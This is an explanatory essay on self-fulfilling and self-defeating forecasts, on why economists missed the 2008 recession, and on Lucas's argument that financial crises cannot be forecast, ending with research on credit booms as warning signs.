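# Economists' forecasting failures, the Lucas critique and reflexive systems, and what they imply for forecasts of AI

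## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Governments, companies and households use economists' forecasts of growth, prices, unemployment and financial crises to make decisions, and those decisions are part of what the economists were trying to forecast. Reflexivity is this two-way influence between what people believe about a system and what the system does. (The investor George Soros uses the same word for a narrower theory about financial markets.) Reflexivity can make a forecast come true that would otherwise have failed, or fail when it would otherwise have been right. The companies that build AI systems, their investors and the governments that regulate them also follow predictions of what those systems will be able to do. But forecasts also fail for reasons unrelated to their readers, and it is easy to blame reflexivity for what was simply a bad forecast.

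### A bank run, a traffic jam and an eclipse

The standard example of a forecast that makes itself true is a bank run set in 1932, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank is doing well until a Wednesday when factory workers, who have heard a false rumour that it is insolvent, start queuing to withdraw their money. A bank keeps only part of its depositors' money in cash and holds the rest in loans and securities that it cannot sell at full value in a day, so even a sound bank fails if enough depositors want their money at once. Anyone who believes the rumour therefore has good reason to withdraw before the others, and the growing queue persuades people who had doubted it. By the end of Thursday, the rumour has made the bank insolvent.

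This fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false and provokes the behaviour that makes it true. He also described a consequence he called a "reign of error", in which whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along. Anyone who scores forecasters by their results would have to count the rumour as a correct forecast.

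Suppose a radio station warns of a heavy jam on one of two roads into a city. Drivers who hear the warning take the other road, and the first one stays clear. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses one model for both the drivers and the depositors. Each person $i$ expects some share $Z_i$ of the others to take a certain action, and has a personal threshold $Z_i^*$ at which their choice changes. A driver takes road A if $Z_i < Z_i^*$ and road B if $Z_i > Z_i^*$; if the roads are equally good, the threshold is one half. The inequality is reversed for a depositor, who leaves her money in the bank only if $Z_i > Z_i^*$.

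If everyone has a threshold of one half and believes what they hear, a forecast that 80% of drivers will take road A makes all of them switch to B. The true share is then zero, and the forecast is wrong by 80 points. Under the same assumptions, if depositors who would all have stayed put hear that only 20% of them will leave their money in, all of them withdraw. The true share is again zero, but this forecast is wrong by 20 points, and it would have been wrong by 80 if nobody had heard it. Announcing a forecast can therefore make it more or less accurate, depending on whether its audience gains by doing what others do or by doing the opposite. Palacio-Vera calls the depositors "trackers" and the drivers "hermits", and allows for groups that mix the two.

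Announcing an eclipse doesn't change it, because the moon keeps to its path whatever anyone expects. Merton made the same point about Halley's comet and concluded that only in human affairs do forecasts change what they forecast. Philosophers of science disputed that. Adolf Grünbaum offered the counterexample of a guided missile, which hits its target because a computer predicts that it will miss and sends it a correction. Roger Buck replied that a missile follows instructions and doesn't act on beliefs. The philosopher Yotam Harel recounts this exchange in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) and gives cases that do involve beliefs. In one, zoologists expected the snow leopard to die out, governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its list of endangered animals. Harel regards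 this as a clear case of people undoing a natural-science forecast. It may be less clear than that, since a species can also leave the list because biologists have counted it better. But he seems right that people can undo some forecasts in the natural sciences. They can't undo the eclipse forecast because nobody can move the moon, but they can act on a forecast of hotel prices along the eclipse's path and change those prices, even though that forecast comes from the same astronomy.

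### Public and private predictions

A public prediction is one that a forecaster announces to the people whose behaviour it describes, and a private prediction is one she keeps from them. Her private prediction can be right even when her public one is wrong. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster knows that the share of a group who cooperate will be half of whatever share she announces. She announces seven-eighths and privately predicts seven-sixteenths, which is correct.

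A self-fulfilling prediction comes true, or closer to true, because people act on it, while a self-defeating prediction fails or becomes less accurate for the same reason. Merton mentioned the self-defeating kind only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists other names for these effects, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and several later terms.

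In economics the usual illustration of a self-defeating prediction is Buck's, from 1963. An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers read the forecast, believe it and put their land to other uses. So many of them do this that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. Buck used the example to work out when a prediction counts as reflexive, and Harel sets out the four conditions he arrived at. In plainer words they are:

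1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publication status had been different (a public prediction kept private, say).
2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs that moved them if the publication status had been different.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the forecaster, to the person who calls the prediction reflexive or to that person's audience.

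The wheat forecast meets all four conditions, provided the economist hadn't expected growers to read it. The fourth condition seems meant to exclude routine announcements. A theatre that announces a play for eight o'clock also relies on people believing the announcement and turning up, but nobody finds that puzzling. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, agreed with Buck that whether a forecast counts as reflexive should depend on a background idea of normal conditions. The drawback is that the same forecast can stop counting as reflexive once everybody has learned to expect the reaction, even though the reaction is as strong as before.

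Buck's first condition is demanding in a different way, because publication has to flip the prediction from true to false or the reverse. Matthew Kopec relaxed this in 2011. On his account a prediction is already reflexive if its publication changes the probability of the predicted event:

$$\Pr(E \mid \text{published}) \neq \Pr(E \mid \text{not published})$$

Suppose that a gloomy forecast makes firms cautious and raises the chance of a recession from 30% to 40%, but the recession doesn't come. Buck would not call the forecast reflexive, because it would have been false either way, but Kopec would, because it changed the probability. Kopec's definition suits economics better, since an economic forecast is usually only one of many influences on the outcome. But it also makes almost any widely read forecast reflexive, because almost any such forecast must shift some probability by some amount.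 Calling a forecast reflexive in this sense therefore conveys very little unless we also say how big the shift was.

Harel also objects to definitions that mention only publication and its effects. For example, a scientist might predict how many newspaper articles about science will appear this year. Editors find the prediction amusing and report on it, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Publication made the prediction true, yet no editor believed it or even needed to understand it. Harel wants to count only cases in which people react to what the prediction says. That restriction is worth keeping because, without it, the definition doesn't separate the effects of a forecast's content from those of the forecaster's fame.

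### Forecasts, policies and descriptions

People also react to policies, as Merton's own sequel to the bank story shows. By his figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year did so over the four years around the crash of 1929. Then the federal government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, and the average over the next twelve years was 28. A depositor who knows that the government will repay her has no reason to join the queue, however alarming the rumour. She relies on a policy regime, meaning the rule by which an authority acts over time. One rescue of one bank would have reassured her much less than a standing promise to cover every failure.

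A promise of this kind can make other people's predictions wrong, but it cannot fulfil or defeat itself as a prediction can, because it is neither true nor false. An economist who had projected the failure rate of the 1920s forward would have predicted more than twenty times the actual rate. It is harder to say how much of the drop insurance caused. The other laws took effect around the same time, many of the weakest banks had presumably closed already, and the figures don't separate sound banks that failed because of rumours from insolvent ones.

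People also act on theories and descriptions, which are general and carry no date. Merton's main concern in 1948 was racial discrimination, and his example was the American trade unions. White unionists described Black workers as strikebreakers and kept them out. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many other jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists then cited this as evidence. Merton argued that the exclusion came first, since Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun admitting Black workers. According to Grünbaum, Buck doubted that self-fulfilling prediction was the right model for discrimination. The doubt is reasonable, since nobody announced a forecast and the unionists acted on a description of other people. In the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effects", the people described are the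 ones who react.

Harel notes that a theory can be public even when no forecast is. Wheat growers who know the economist's price model can work out next year's price themselves and change their planting. Anyone looking for a published forecast that misled them would find none.

### Why forecasts fail when nobody reacts

In 1936, twelve years before the bank story, Merton listed reasons why actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Adriana Mica, 2015) gives them as ignorance, complexity, error, the pull of immediate interests, the pull of basic values, and public predictions. It seems reasonable to treat the publication of a prediction as one possible cause among several before looking at the evidence in a particular case.

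In the wheat example, the price could have risen for several reasons after the economist forecast a fall. Growers may have read the forecast and planted less. The economist's model may have left out foreign buyers, who then bought large amounts, in which case the forecast failed because a mechanism was missing. The survey of planted land may have been wrong, which is a failure of data. The economist may have had bad incentives, such as working for a milling company that likes to hear of low prices, or being afraid to differ from every other economist. Hail may also have damaged the crop. People usually underrate chance as an explanation. Someone who correctly gives a glut an 80% probability will see no glut one year in five, so a single miss is weak evidence against the method.

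The price is higher than the forecast under all of these explanations, so the economist needs other evidence to tell them apart. If the growers reacted, they planted less after publication than they had intended before it, and those who had read the forecast cut back more than those who hadn't. If it hailed, there will be flattened fields. A missing mechanism is a reason to change the model, but a model that failed only because growers believed its forecast may have described the market well as it stood. Grünbaum calls this second kind of failure spurious disconfirmation, and uses spurious confirmation for a prediction that succeeds only because people acted on it.

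In a financial crisis, it is easy to confuse a forecast that changes its own outcome with one that fails because people reacted to something else. Suppose an economist wrote in a private notebook, on the Tuesday before the run, that the Last National Bank would still be open on Friday. He was wrong because depositors reacted to a rumour and to one another. The rumour helped cause the failure it predicted, but nobody had seen the notebook, so his forecast had no effect on the run. He made the ordinary mistake of leaving out how depositors behave when they hear bad news about their bank.

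### Four questions for any case

The first step is to establish which quantity or event was forecast, by what date, and with what probability. A vague warning of trouble can hardly fail, so nobody can show that people's reaction to it made it fail. If people were responding to a policy or a theory rather than a forecast, this is the place to say so.

A reaction also requires people who heard the forecast, believed it and had the means to act on it. Drivers who hear a traffic forecast, for example, can take another road. But an economist's warning, though public, may not change any banker's behaviour if it appears in a journal that no banker reads.

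The third question is how those people reacted. Depositors withdraw cash, growers switch crops, legislators pass a law. Harel sorts reactions by whether the forecaster could have foreseen them and whether the people reacting want the forecast to fail. Growers switch crops for profit and falsify the forecast by accident. An economist who knows their habits might allow for this in advance (whether such an allowance can always be found is a mathematical question, which economists took up in 1954). The economist cannot allow for an invention that nobody had thought of when the forecast came out, or for opponents who wait for the number and then try to prove it wrong. Harel suggests that firms under price controls are sometimes such opponents, holding back supply to discredit the official who set the price, though he concedes that this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide it.

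Evidence is usually thinnest on the size of the effect. Measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had heard the forecast, which nobody can observe. Merton could say that his bank would have survived for many years without the rumour only because the bank was an invented example. For real cases, Harel proposes checking whether the theory's predictions were accurate before people believed it and inaccurate afterwards. This test uses existing data, but other things also change between the two periods, and it offers little help with a one-off event that has no earlier period to compare. Comparing people who heard the forecast with people who didn't is better where possible. Otherwise, one can at least ask whether those who reacted controlled enough money, land or votes to have moved the outcome as far as it moved.

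## The 2008 financial crisis and the economists who missed it

American house prices began to fall in the summer of 2006. Banks and investors around the world owned securities whose value depended on American mortgages, many of them "subprime" loans to people with poor credit. As the losses mounted, lenders stopped trusting one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, and the recession that had begun in the United States became the worst in decades. Economists published numerical forecasts throughout, so it is easy to establish how wrong they were.

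### What forecasters expected

In October 2007, the research staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. According to 2011 estimates, it shrank by 3.3%. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, compared this 5.9-point miss with forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, which implied a 70% chance that the forecast would be within 1.3 points of actual growth. In April 2008, the staff also underestimated unemployment at the end of 2009 by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people.

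Potter added, in reply to readers, that the first official estimates for 2008 showed only a mild contraction, so part of the 5.9 points comes from later corrections to the data. The unemployment rate is the fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it, and the staff forecast it very badly.

Their forecasts stayed close to the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of more than fifty business economists. According to the magazine Financial Advisor, the economists Lansing and Pyle found that the Federal Reserve's policy committee did not anticipate the recession that started in December 2007, underestimated it once it had begun and then expected too fast a recovery. The think tank AIER says the staff of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington did not forecast a major recession until December 2008, a year after it had started.

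The New York staff also published probabilities, and until the autumn of 2008 they gave a recession as deep as the real one no more than a 15% chance. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that American share prices had by then fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to have depressions. When the staff took this into account, the probability rose to about 50%. The staff's usual data had therefore left out useful evidence, although this evidence existed only after the stock market had fallen.

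The best-known international figures come from Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He found that 49 countries had a recession in 2009 and that the consensus of economists a year earlier had predicted none of them, as Bloomberg's *What Are Economists Getting Wrong Today?* reports. His sample had 77 countries, according to a Financial Times article quoted by the website Trading Game. *There will be growth in the spring* (Ahir and Loungani, 2014) used a later cut-off and found that private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. For the 2009 recessions, that was September 2008, the month Lehman failed.

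This was unusual only in scale. Loungani had found that private forecasters predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead, and he wrote on his blog, The Unassuming Economist (2012), that about 40 were still undetected seven months before they began. Official forecasters have done no better. Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting looked at 469 downturns since 1988 and found that the IMF had predicted only four of them by the spring of the preceding year, and was forecasting 111 slumps by the spring of the year itself (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). The peculiarities of 2008 therefore can't explain most of these failures.

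Forecasters also predict recessions that don't happen, though less often. In September 2009, with the crisis fresh in their minds, they predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and were right about three. In late 2022, most private forecasters thought a US recession in 2023 was more likely than not, but the economy grew by more than 2%. They probably overestimated the damage that higher interest rates would do. The prediction was probably not self-defeating, because firms that expected a recession would have hired and invested less, making one more likely. The Federal Reserve could have prevented a recession by cutting rates, but it kept raising them until July 2023.

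### The people who warned

When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question. Its two convenors, Besley and Hennessy (2009), told her in a letter, *The Global Financial Crisis*, that many people had foreseen the crisis but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity.

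Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the most famous warning at a conference of central bankers in August 2005. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005), traced the danger to how investment managers are paid. A manager who has to beat his rivals benefits from taking risks that bring in steady income but very occasionally cause an enormous loss, because clients notice the income and can't easily see the risk. He also benefits from buying what other managers are buying, since few clients will blame him for losing money when everyone else does. The financial system can therefore look safer in most years while a rare disaster becomes more likely or more severe. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, responded the same morning with *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005), which set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine",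 after the Fed's chairman. The doctrine held that private interest and new technology in a stable economy would generally make people better off.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, repeatedly expressed concern that market prices didn't reflect the risks. One of its economists, Claudio Borio, argued in 2004 that the growth of markets in tradable securities might make a sudden shortage of cash more likely. He argued that a bank might be unable to raise money by selling securities when it needed to, contrary to the usual view that it always could.

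Dirk Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, went looking for people who had been more specific. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, listed twelve who had publicly predicted that a fall in house prices would lead to a recession, had explained why and had attached some timing to it. Rajan and Borio are not on the list because they gave no dates. The twelve mostly worried about debt. As house prices rise, households can borrow more against their homes. They spend some of that money and use some of it to bid house prices up further, while their interest payments take a growing share of their income. Spending by then depends on a continuous flow of new loans, so a recession can start when borrowing merely slows down, even before anybody defaults. Some of the forecasts did much better than others:

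| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurt Richebächer, newsletter writer | September 2001: the US housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a deep recession | The recession began more than six years later |
| Fred Harrison, commentator | 2005: British property would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008, following an 18-year cycle in land prices | British house prices started to fall in November 2007 |
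| Dean Baker, economist | November 2006: US output would fall by 0.7% in 2007 | Output grew by about 2% that year; a recession began in December |
| Steve Keen, economist | December 2006: Australia would soon be in recession and perhaps already was | Australia avoided a recession in 2008–09 |
| Wynne Godley and colleagues | April 2007: US growth would slow almost to zero by 2008, and unemployment would rise and stay high | Output fell sharply and unemployment rose |

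Godley's forecast is impressive because it came before the crisis, gave a date and erred only in being too mild. Keen's is on Bezemer's list largely because Bezemer was writing in mid-2009, when the Reserve Bank of Australia was forecasting that Australian output would shrink that year. Output grew that year instead.

Bezemer knew that some forecasters would be right by chance. If a thousand commentators each have a 2% chance of predicting a crash in any given year, about twenty will have predicted it when it comes, and journalists will interview them. He argued that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas his twelve shared an "accounting" view of the economy, which tracks who owes what to whom. But people who always worry about debt also share a theory, and they hold it even in years without a crash. The twelve also shared their view rather loosely. By Bezemer's own account,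 only Keen, Godley and Michael Hudson presented explicit accounting models, while Harrison relied on a cycle in land prices and two others followed the Austrian School, which distrusts growth that comes from credit.

Judging the debt theory requires knowing what share of the warnings based on it preceded a crisis, but Bezemer didn't collect the warnings that no crisis followed. (Other researchers have since done this kind of count with long records of credit and asset prices, partly in answer to Robert Lucas, who argued in 2009 that nobody can forecast such crises.) A warning can also correctly predict trouble but misidentify its source. An economist who expected a run on the dollar, for example, had not predicted the failure of American banks. Spaventa (2009) notes in *The Economists and the Crisis* that most of the large literature on global trade imbalances was about currency crises.

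### Rival explanations

Besley and Hennessy blamed the failure mainly on a lack of "collective imagination". They also said that each risk manager studied only part of the system and that no authority was responsible for the whole. One large British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. Potter's review supports their second explanation. The New York staff understood the danger of a financial crisis well from the middle of 2007 but didn't work out what a crisis would do to jobs and output until 2008. "Imagination" therefore seems like the wrong word, at least for them, because they had thought of a crisis but underestimated its consequences.

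Ten economists found the Academy's answer inadequate and wrote to the Queen themselves. Their reply, *Letter to the Queen*, drafted by Hodgson (2009), blamed the training of economists, which concentrated on mathematical technique and left out history, psychology and institutions. The ten also complained that mainstream economists had promoted the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect all available information. Potter's review gives this complaint some support, as it concedes that reliance on the hypothesis had dulled the staff's awareness of the risks in new kinds of mortgage.

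But if training were the main cause, economists with other views should have done better. Rajan made this objection in a column for The National, *Why the experts failed to foresee the crisis*. Behavioural economists, who scoff at market efficiency, did not predict the crisis as a group, and neither did progressive economists who distrust free markets. Bad training may have kept economists from looking hard at mortgage finance, but forecasters were missing recessions long before 2008. Ahir and Loungani cite work from 1972 that found forecasters had missed every turning point in the US economy.

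Rajan's own explanation was specialisation. Economists already had models of cash shortages, of bankers who count on a government rescue and of irrational booms, but the people who studied banks didn't talk to the people who studied housing or the whole economy. Academics gained little from working across fields, and most avoided forecasting because it could only damage their reputations. The New York Fed again fits this explanation fairly well. Its staff published work in 2004 and 2005 that found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, and two colleagues did not publish a detailed analysis of the bad incentives in subprime lending until March 2008. The explanation is persuasive for academic economists but less so for the private forecasters in Loungani's counts, whose job is to look at the whole economy and who missed the recessions anyway.

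Incentives may matter more for forecasters. Ahir and Loungani suggest that a forecaster may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain by correctly predicting one. They could rule out inattention, because forecasters revised their numbers every month, but not by enough. The false alarm over 2023 seems to count against the incentive theory, because so many forecasters predicted a recession, though a forecaster takes very little risk by predicting one when everybody else does.

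Another common complaint is that the models had no financial sector. Bezemer examined a model that the firm Macroeconomic Advisers sold to American policymakers. Its roughly 600 variables did not include household debt or flows of credit, so it could not have produced a recession that began with too much debt. In September 2007 the firm's chairman put the chance of a recession below 50%. Krugman claimed more broadly in 2009 that nothing in the prevailing models suggested such a collapse was possible. Rajan said economists had plenty of suitable models. They can both be right, because the models of bank panics were used by specialists in finance, while forecasters used other ones.

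Economists have since added financial sectors to their forecasting models. The critic Storm objects that each new model explains the crash in hindsight, using its own small, ad hoc friction. The objection is fair, because it is much easier to build a model that reproduces a known crisis than one that predicts the next. The missing financial sector also can't fully explain the forecasting failures, since forecasters missed many recessions that weren't caused by a banking crisis.

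### Sudden shifts in averages

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon offered a more technical explanation, which they summarised on VoxEU in *Why DSGEs crash during crises*. In dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use, households and firms plan ahead, and the economy returns to its long-run path after random shocks. Hendry and Mizon distinguish ordinary shocks, which are unlucky draws from a known distribution, from "location shifts", in which the distribution's average changes without warning.

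Suppose growth next period is $y_{t+1} = \mu_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $\mu$ is the average and $\varepsilon$ is luck, which is zero on average. A forecaster who knows only the old average predicts $\mu_t$. Her error is

$$y_{t+1} - \mu_t = (\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Luck cancels out over many forecasts, but the term in brackets remains. If the average has dropped, her forecasts will keep being too high until she learns the new average. The Federal Reserve's committee made this kind of error when it repeatedly expected too fast a recovery.

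The shift also undermines the way the models represent expectations. To work out what households do today, a modeller has to specify what they think they will expect tomorrow. She relies on the law of iterated expectations, a theorem under which today's best guess of tomorrow's forecast is today's forecast. Someone with a fair coin, for example, puts the chance of heads at 50% and expects to say the same tomorrow. If somebody swaps in a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, her expectation is wrong, and she had no way to foresee it. Similarly, the households in a DSGE model keep planning with averages that no longer hold, while real households notice the change and alter their plans.

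Such shifts are common. British unemployment since 1860 falls into four periods with different averages, divided by the two world wars and the upheavals around 1979. Hendry and Mizon also simulated an economy and found that changing different parts of it could produce almost the same V-shaped slump. So an economist who notices a shift at once may still take a long time to find out what has changed.

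There are two reasons to doubt that the problem is fatal to the models. The economics blog longandvariable, in *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, objected that DSGE models with changing parameters and variances already exist. And the New York Fed's DSGE model did reasonably well after the crisis. *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the model was about as accurate as private forecasters and better on growth than the median forecast of the Fed's policy committee. But a slow recovery is easier to forecast than a crash, and matching forecasters with a poor record is only weak evidence in the model's favor.

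A shift in average growth may surprise one forecaster and not another. A model without debt offered no reason for growth to fall to a new average, but Godley's group tracked household debt and had forecast a fall. Hendry and Mizon show convincingly how forecasts go wrong once an average has moved, but whether anyone could have foreseen the move depends on what was in the model, particularly debt and banks.

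### Was any of it reflexive?

None of these explanations depends on economists having published their forecasts. The missed recessions would be self-defeating predictions only if people believed the forecasts of growth and then did something that stopped the growth, such as building too many factories. That surely happened somewhere, but the misses look like ordinary slowness to learn. Forecasters missed recessions in much the same way in the 1990s, in countries where their forecasts had very different audiences, and they were slow to cut their numbers even after the bad news had arrived.

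During the crisis, lenders pulled their money out of banks partly because they feared that other lenders would, as the depositors did in Merton's story. George Soros saw the crisis as an example of his theory of reflexivity. But the lenders were reacting to losses and to each other rather than to economists' forecasts of growth.

Warnings could have been reflexive in a more useful way, by prompting action that made them wrong. If regulators had believed Rajan in 2005 and forced banks to hold more capital, there might have been no crisis, and people would now remember him as an alarmist. They didn't, so his warning had little chance of preventing the crisis. In 2009, American officials used the same effect on purpose when they tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a recession longer and deeper than the consensus expected. According to Potter, the idea was that banks with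 enough capital to keep lending in such a recession would make it less likely.

### The Great Moderation and borrowing

From the mid-1980s, growth and inflation in the United States fluctuated much less than before. Economists called this the Great Moderation, and many of them partly credited better economic policy. If households, banks and investors came to expect the calm to last, they would have felt safe borrowing and lending more, and the extra debt would have made the next downturn much worse. This would be a reflexive failure, because the expectation of calm would have helped to end it, as a self-defeating prediction does.

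The best evidence for this is that William Dudley and Edward McKelvey of Goldman Sachs described the mechanism in advance. In January 1997 they wrote that "longer stretches of economic growth imply greater leverage and complacency" and therefore greater financial problems when a recession comes. (Leverage means borrowing to invest.) Potter quotes them and calls complacency the biggest failure. Colander, Goldberg and colleagues argue in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession* (2009) that economists may also have contributed to the crisis, because their risk models encouraged market participants and policymakers to see more stability than there was. A bank that estimates its risks from twenty calm years will conclude that it needs little capital. Besley and Hennessy describe a similar confidence among policymakers, who thought they could deal with the aftermath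 of any bubble because they had done so after technology shares crashed in 2000.

That earlier episode is also a problem for the theory. The long expansion of the 1990s ended in 2001 with a mild recession and no banking crisis, although by Dudley and McKelvey's reasoning it should have ended badly. Calm and debt together are evidently not enough to cause a crisis, since Australia had a long calm and, by Keen's figures, private debt of 147% of output in 2006, yet avoided both a banking crisis and a recession.

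It is also unclear whether belief in the calm caused most of the borrowing. Savings from Asia kept interest rates low, and governments had been loosening the rules on lending since the 1980s. A family that took out a huge mortgage because it expected house prices to rise didn't need to believe that economic growth was stable. Rajan's managers are even harder to explain this way, because they would have taken the same risks while fully expecting a disaster at some point, provided it also hit their rivals.

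Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, tried to quantify the effect of complacency. They concluded that economists who assumed the calm was permanent might have greatly underestimated the chance of a deep recession. But their calculation is about forecasters, and it explains a bad forecast without any reaction from the public. Evidence for the reflexive explanation would have to come from borrowers and lenders. One test would be to compare banks with similar past losses but different views of the future, and see whether the more confident ones lent more.

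Even that comparison would not show whether economists played any part. A loan officer who has seen few defaults in twenty years will lend more freely whether or not she has heard of the Great Moderation. The calm itself may have encouraged most of the borrowing, and the economists who said it would last may have added only a little. They probably added something, because bankers follow central banks closely, but the sequence of calm, debt and crisis would look the same even if they had not.

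The timing also limits how much of the forecasting failure reflexivity can explain. By October 2007, when the New York staff forecast growth of 2.6%, households had already taken on the debt and house prices had been falling for a year. Belief in the calm may have encouraged the borrowing and so helped cause the crisis, but it doesn't explain why forecasters who could look up the level of debt still expected growth.

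## The argument that financial crises cannot be forecast

Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, argued in *In defence of the dismal science* (The Economist, 2009) that economists will never have models that forecast sudden falls in the value of financial assets, because traders would act on the forecasts and so change the prices. Most explanations of why economists missed the crash of 2008 assume that somebody could have forecast it, which Lucas denied.

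### A crash forecast a week ahead

Suppose a public formula that everybody has good reason to trust predicts that a bank's shares will fall from $100 to $70 next Friday. Nobody will pay $100 on Thursday for shares that will be worth $70 a day later, so the price falls on Thursday instead. But then nobody will pay $100 on Wednesday either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. The shares therefore drop to about $70 as soon as the prediction comes out, rather than on Friday.

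Publishing the prediction makes its date wrong, although the fall still happens. A trader who kept the formula to herself could be right about both the fall and its date, and could sell before Friday, provided she didn't sell enough shares to move the price.

Lucas based this argument on the efficient-market hypothesis (that prices already reflect public information), which he credited to his Chicago colleague Eugene Fama. "Efficient" means only that people use information in their own interest, and Lucas complained that critics often took it to mean that prices are good for society. He also thought the hypothesis made it futile to look for regulators who could spot and burst bubbles: "If these people exist, we will not be able to afford them." Anyone with that talent could earn far more by trading.

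### Samuelson's proof and the cost of information

The mathematics behind this goes back to a proof that Paul Samuelson published in 1965. Let $F_t$ be today's price for wheat that a farmer will deliver next July, and let $S_T$ be the price of wheat when July comes. If competition among traders keeps today's price equal to their best forecast, then

$$F_t = E_t[S_T] \quad\text{and}\quad F_{t+1} = E_{t+1}[S_T]$$

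where $E_t$ means the best guess given what traders know on day $t$. By the law of iterated expectations, it follows that

$$E_t[F_{t+1}] = F_t$$

The expected change in the futures price is zero. Traders may know that wheat gets more expensive before a harvest, but the July futures price already reflects that, and only news can move it. Samuelson warned against reading too much into the theorem, which assumes that traders forecast well and so can't prove that they do.

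Fama supplied much of the evidence that share prices come close to this pattern. He also pointed out that every test of this kind depends on a theory of how much return investors demand for taking risks. If shares do unusually well after a slump, investors may have undervalued them, or they may have demanded a higher return for owning shares at a frightening time, in which case the low price was correct.

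Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a more basic difficulty in 1980, concluding that prices must stay inaccurate enough to pay for the research that corrects them. Suppose a fund would have to spend $1 million to read the loan files behind a bank's mortgage securities. If prices instantly reflected what the fund learned, other investors could infer it from the price for free, and the fund would never recover its $1 million. No fund would then read the files, so the price would not reflect the information in them.

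This limits Lucas's argument to formulas that are cheap to obtain and widely known. A formula that requires costly research can work for some time before everyone has it. A few investors studied subprime mortgages closely before 2007, bet against them, and made fortunes after months of losses.

Lucas accepted that researchers had found exceptions to the hypothesis but considered them too small to matter for macroeconomics. Critics replied that nobody could know in advance whether the exceptions would be too small to matter in the next crisis. They accepted that announcing the date of a bank's failure would bring it on sooner, but pointed out that prices can reflect information inaccurately or incompletely. The critics seem right, because a small error in the price of mortgage bonds hardly matters to an investor who owns a few of them but matters a great deal if banks have bought them almost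 entirely with borrowed money.

### What the argument leaves open

Taken strictly, Lucas's argument rules out profitable forecasts that use public information to predict a large fall in a price by a stated date. It does not rule out estimating the probability of a crisis over several years, because investors can know about a risk and still hold an asset if it pays them enough. Suppose everyone knows that there is a 13% chance of a crisis next year and that a crisis would cut share prices by 30%. The expected loss is 3.9%. If shares beat safe bonds by 4.5 percentage points in years without a crisis, the expected gain (87% of 4.5, or about 3.9) offsets that loss. Cautious investors would want somewhat more than 4.5 points, but they would have no reason to sell at once.

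The argument also doesn't cover forecasts of output and employment. Share prices can fall within minutes of bad news, while firms take months to cut investment and lay people off. If markets are efficient, a forecaster can even use the fall in share prices to predict the layoffs, as Barro urged the New York Fed to do in 2008. So the efficient-market hypothesis is a poor excuse for most forecasters' failure to predict recessions.

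Lucas did defend one such forecast. In the summer of 2007, Frederic Mishkin, a Federal Reserve governor, presented simulations that showed only a mild downturn. According to Lucas, they described what to expect if no crisis occurred, and similar models gave very accurate estimates of the fall in private spending once economists could add the news of Lehman's failure. That is a fair defence of the models, but people who hear a conditional forecast also need to know how likely the condition is to hold, which in 2007 meant knowing how likely a crisis was.

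### Credit booms as a warning

Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tried to estimate that kind of probability in 2012, using records from 14 countries going back to 1870. They found that crises tend to follow rapid growth in lending, but the effect was modest. Lending growth one standard deviation above average raised the chance of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points.

In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues got much stronger results by combining credit with asset prices. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% amid widespread bank failures, or when short-term lenders pulled their money out of banks in a panic. By this definition, the chance of a crisis starting in a given country in a given year was about 4%.

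"Predictable Financial Crises" puts a country in the business "red zone" if both business debt and share prices grew quickly over the previous three years. The rise in business debt as a share of GDP had to be in the top fifth of country-years in the sample, or about nine percentage points or more. Growth in share prices, after inflation, had to be in the top third. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way. A crisis began within three years in 45% of business cases and 37% of household cases, compared with about 7% of cases when neither credit nor prices had grown quickly.

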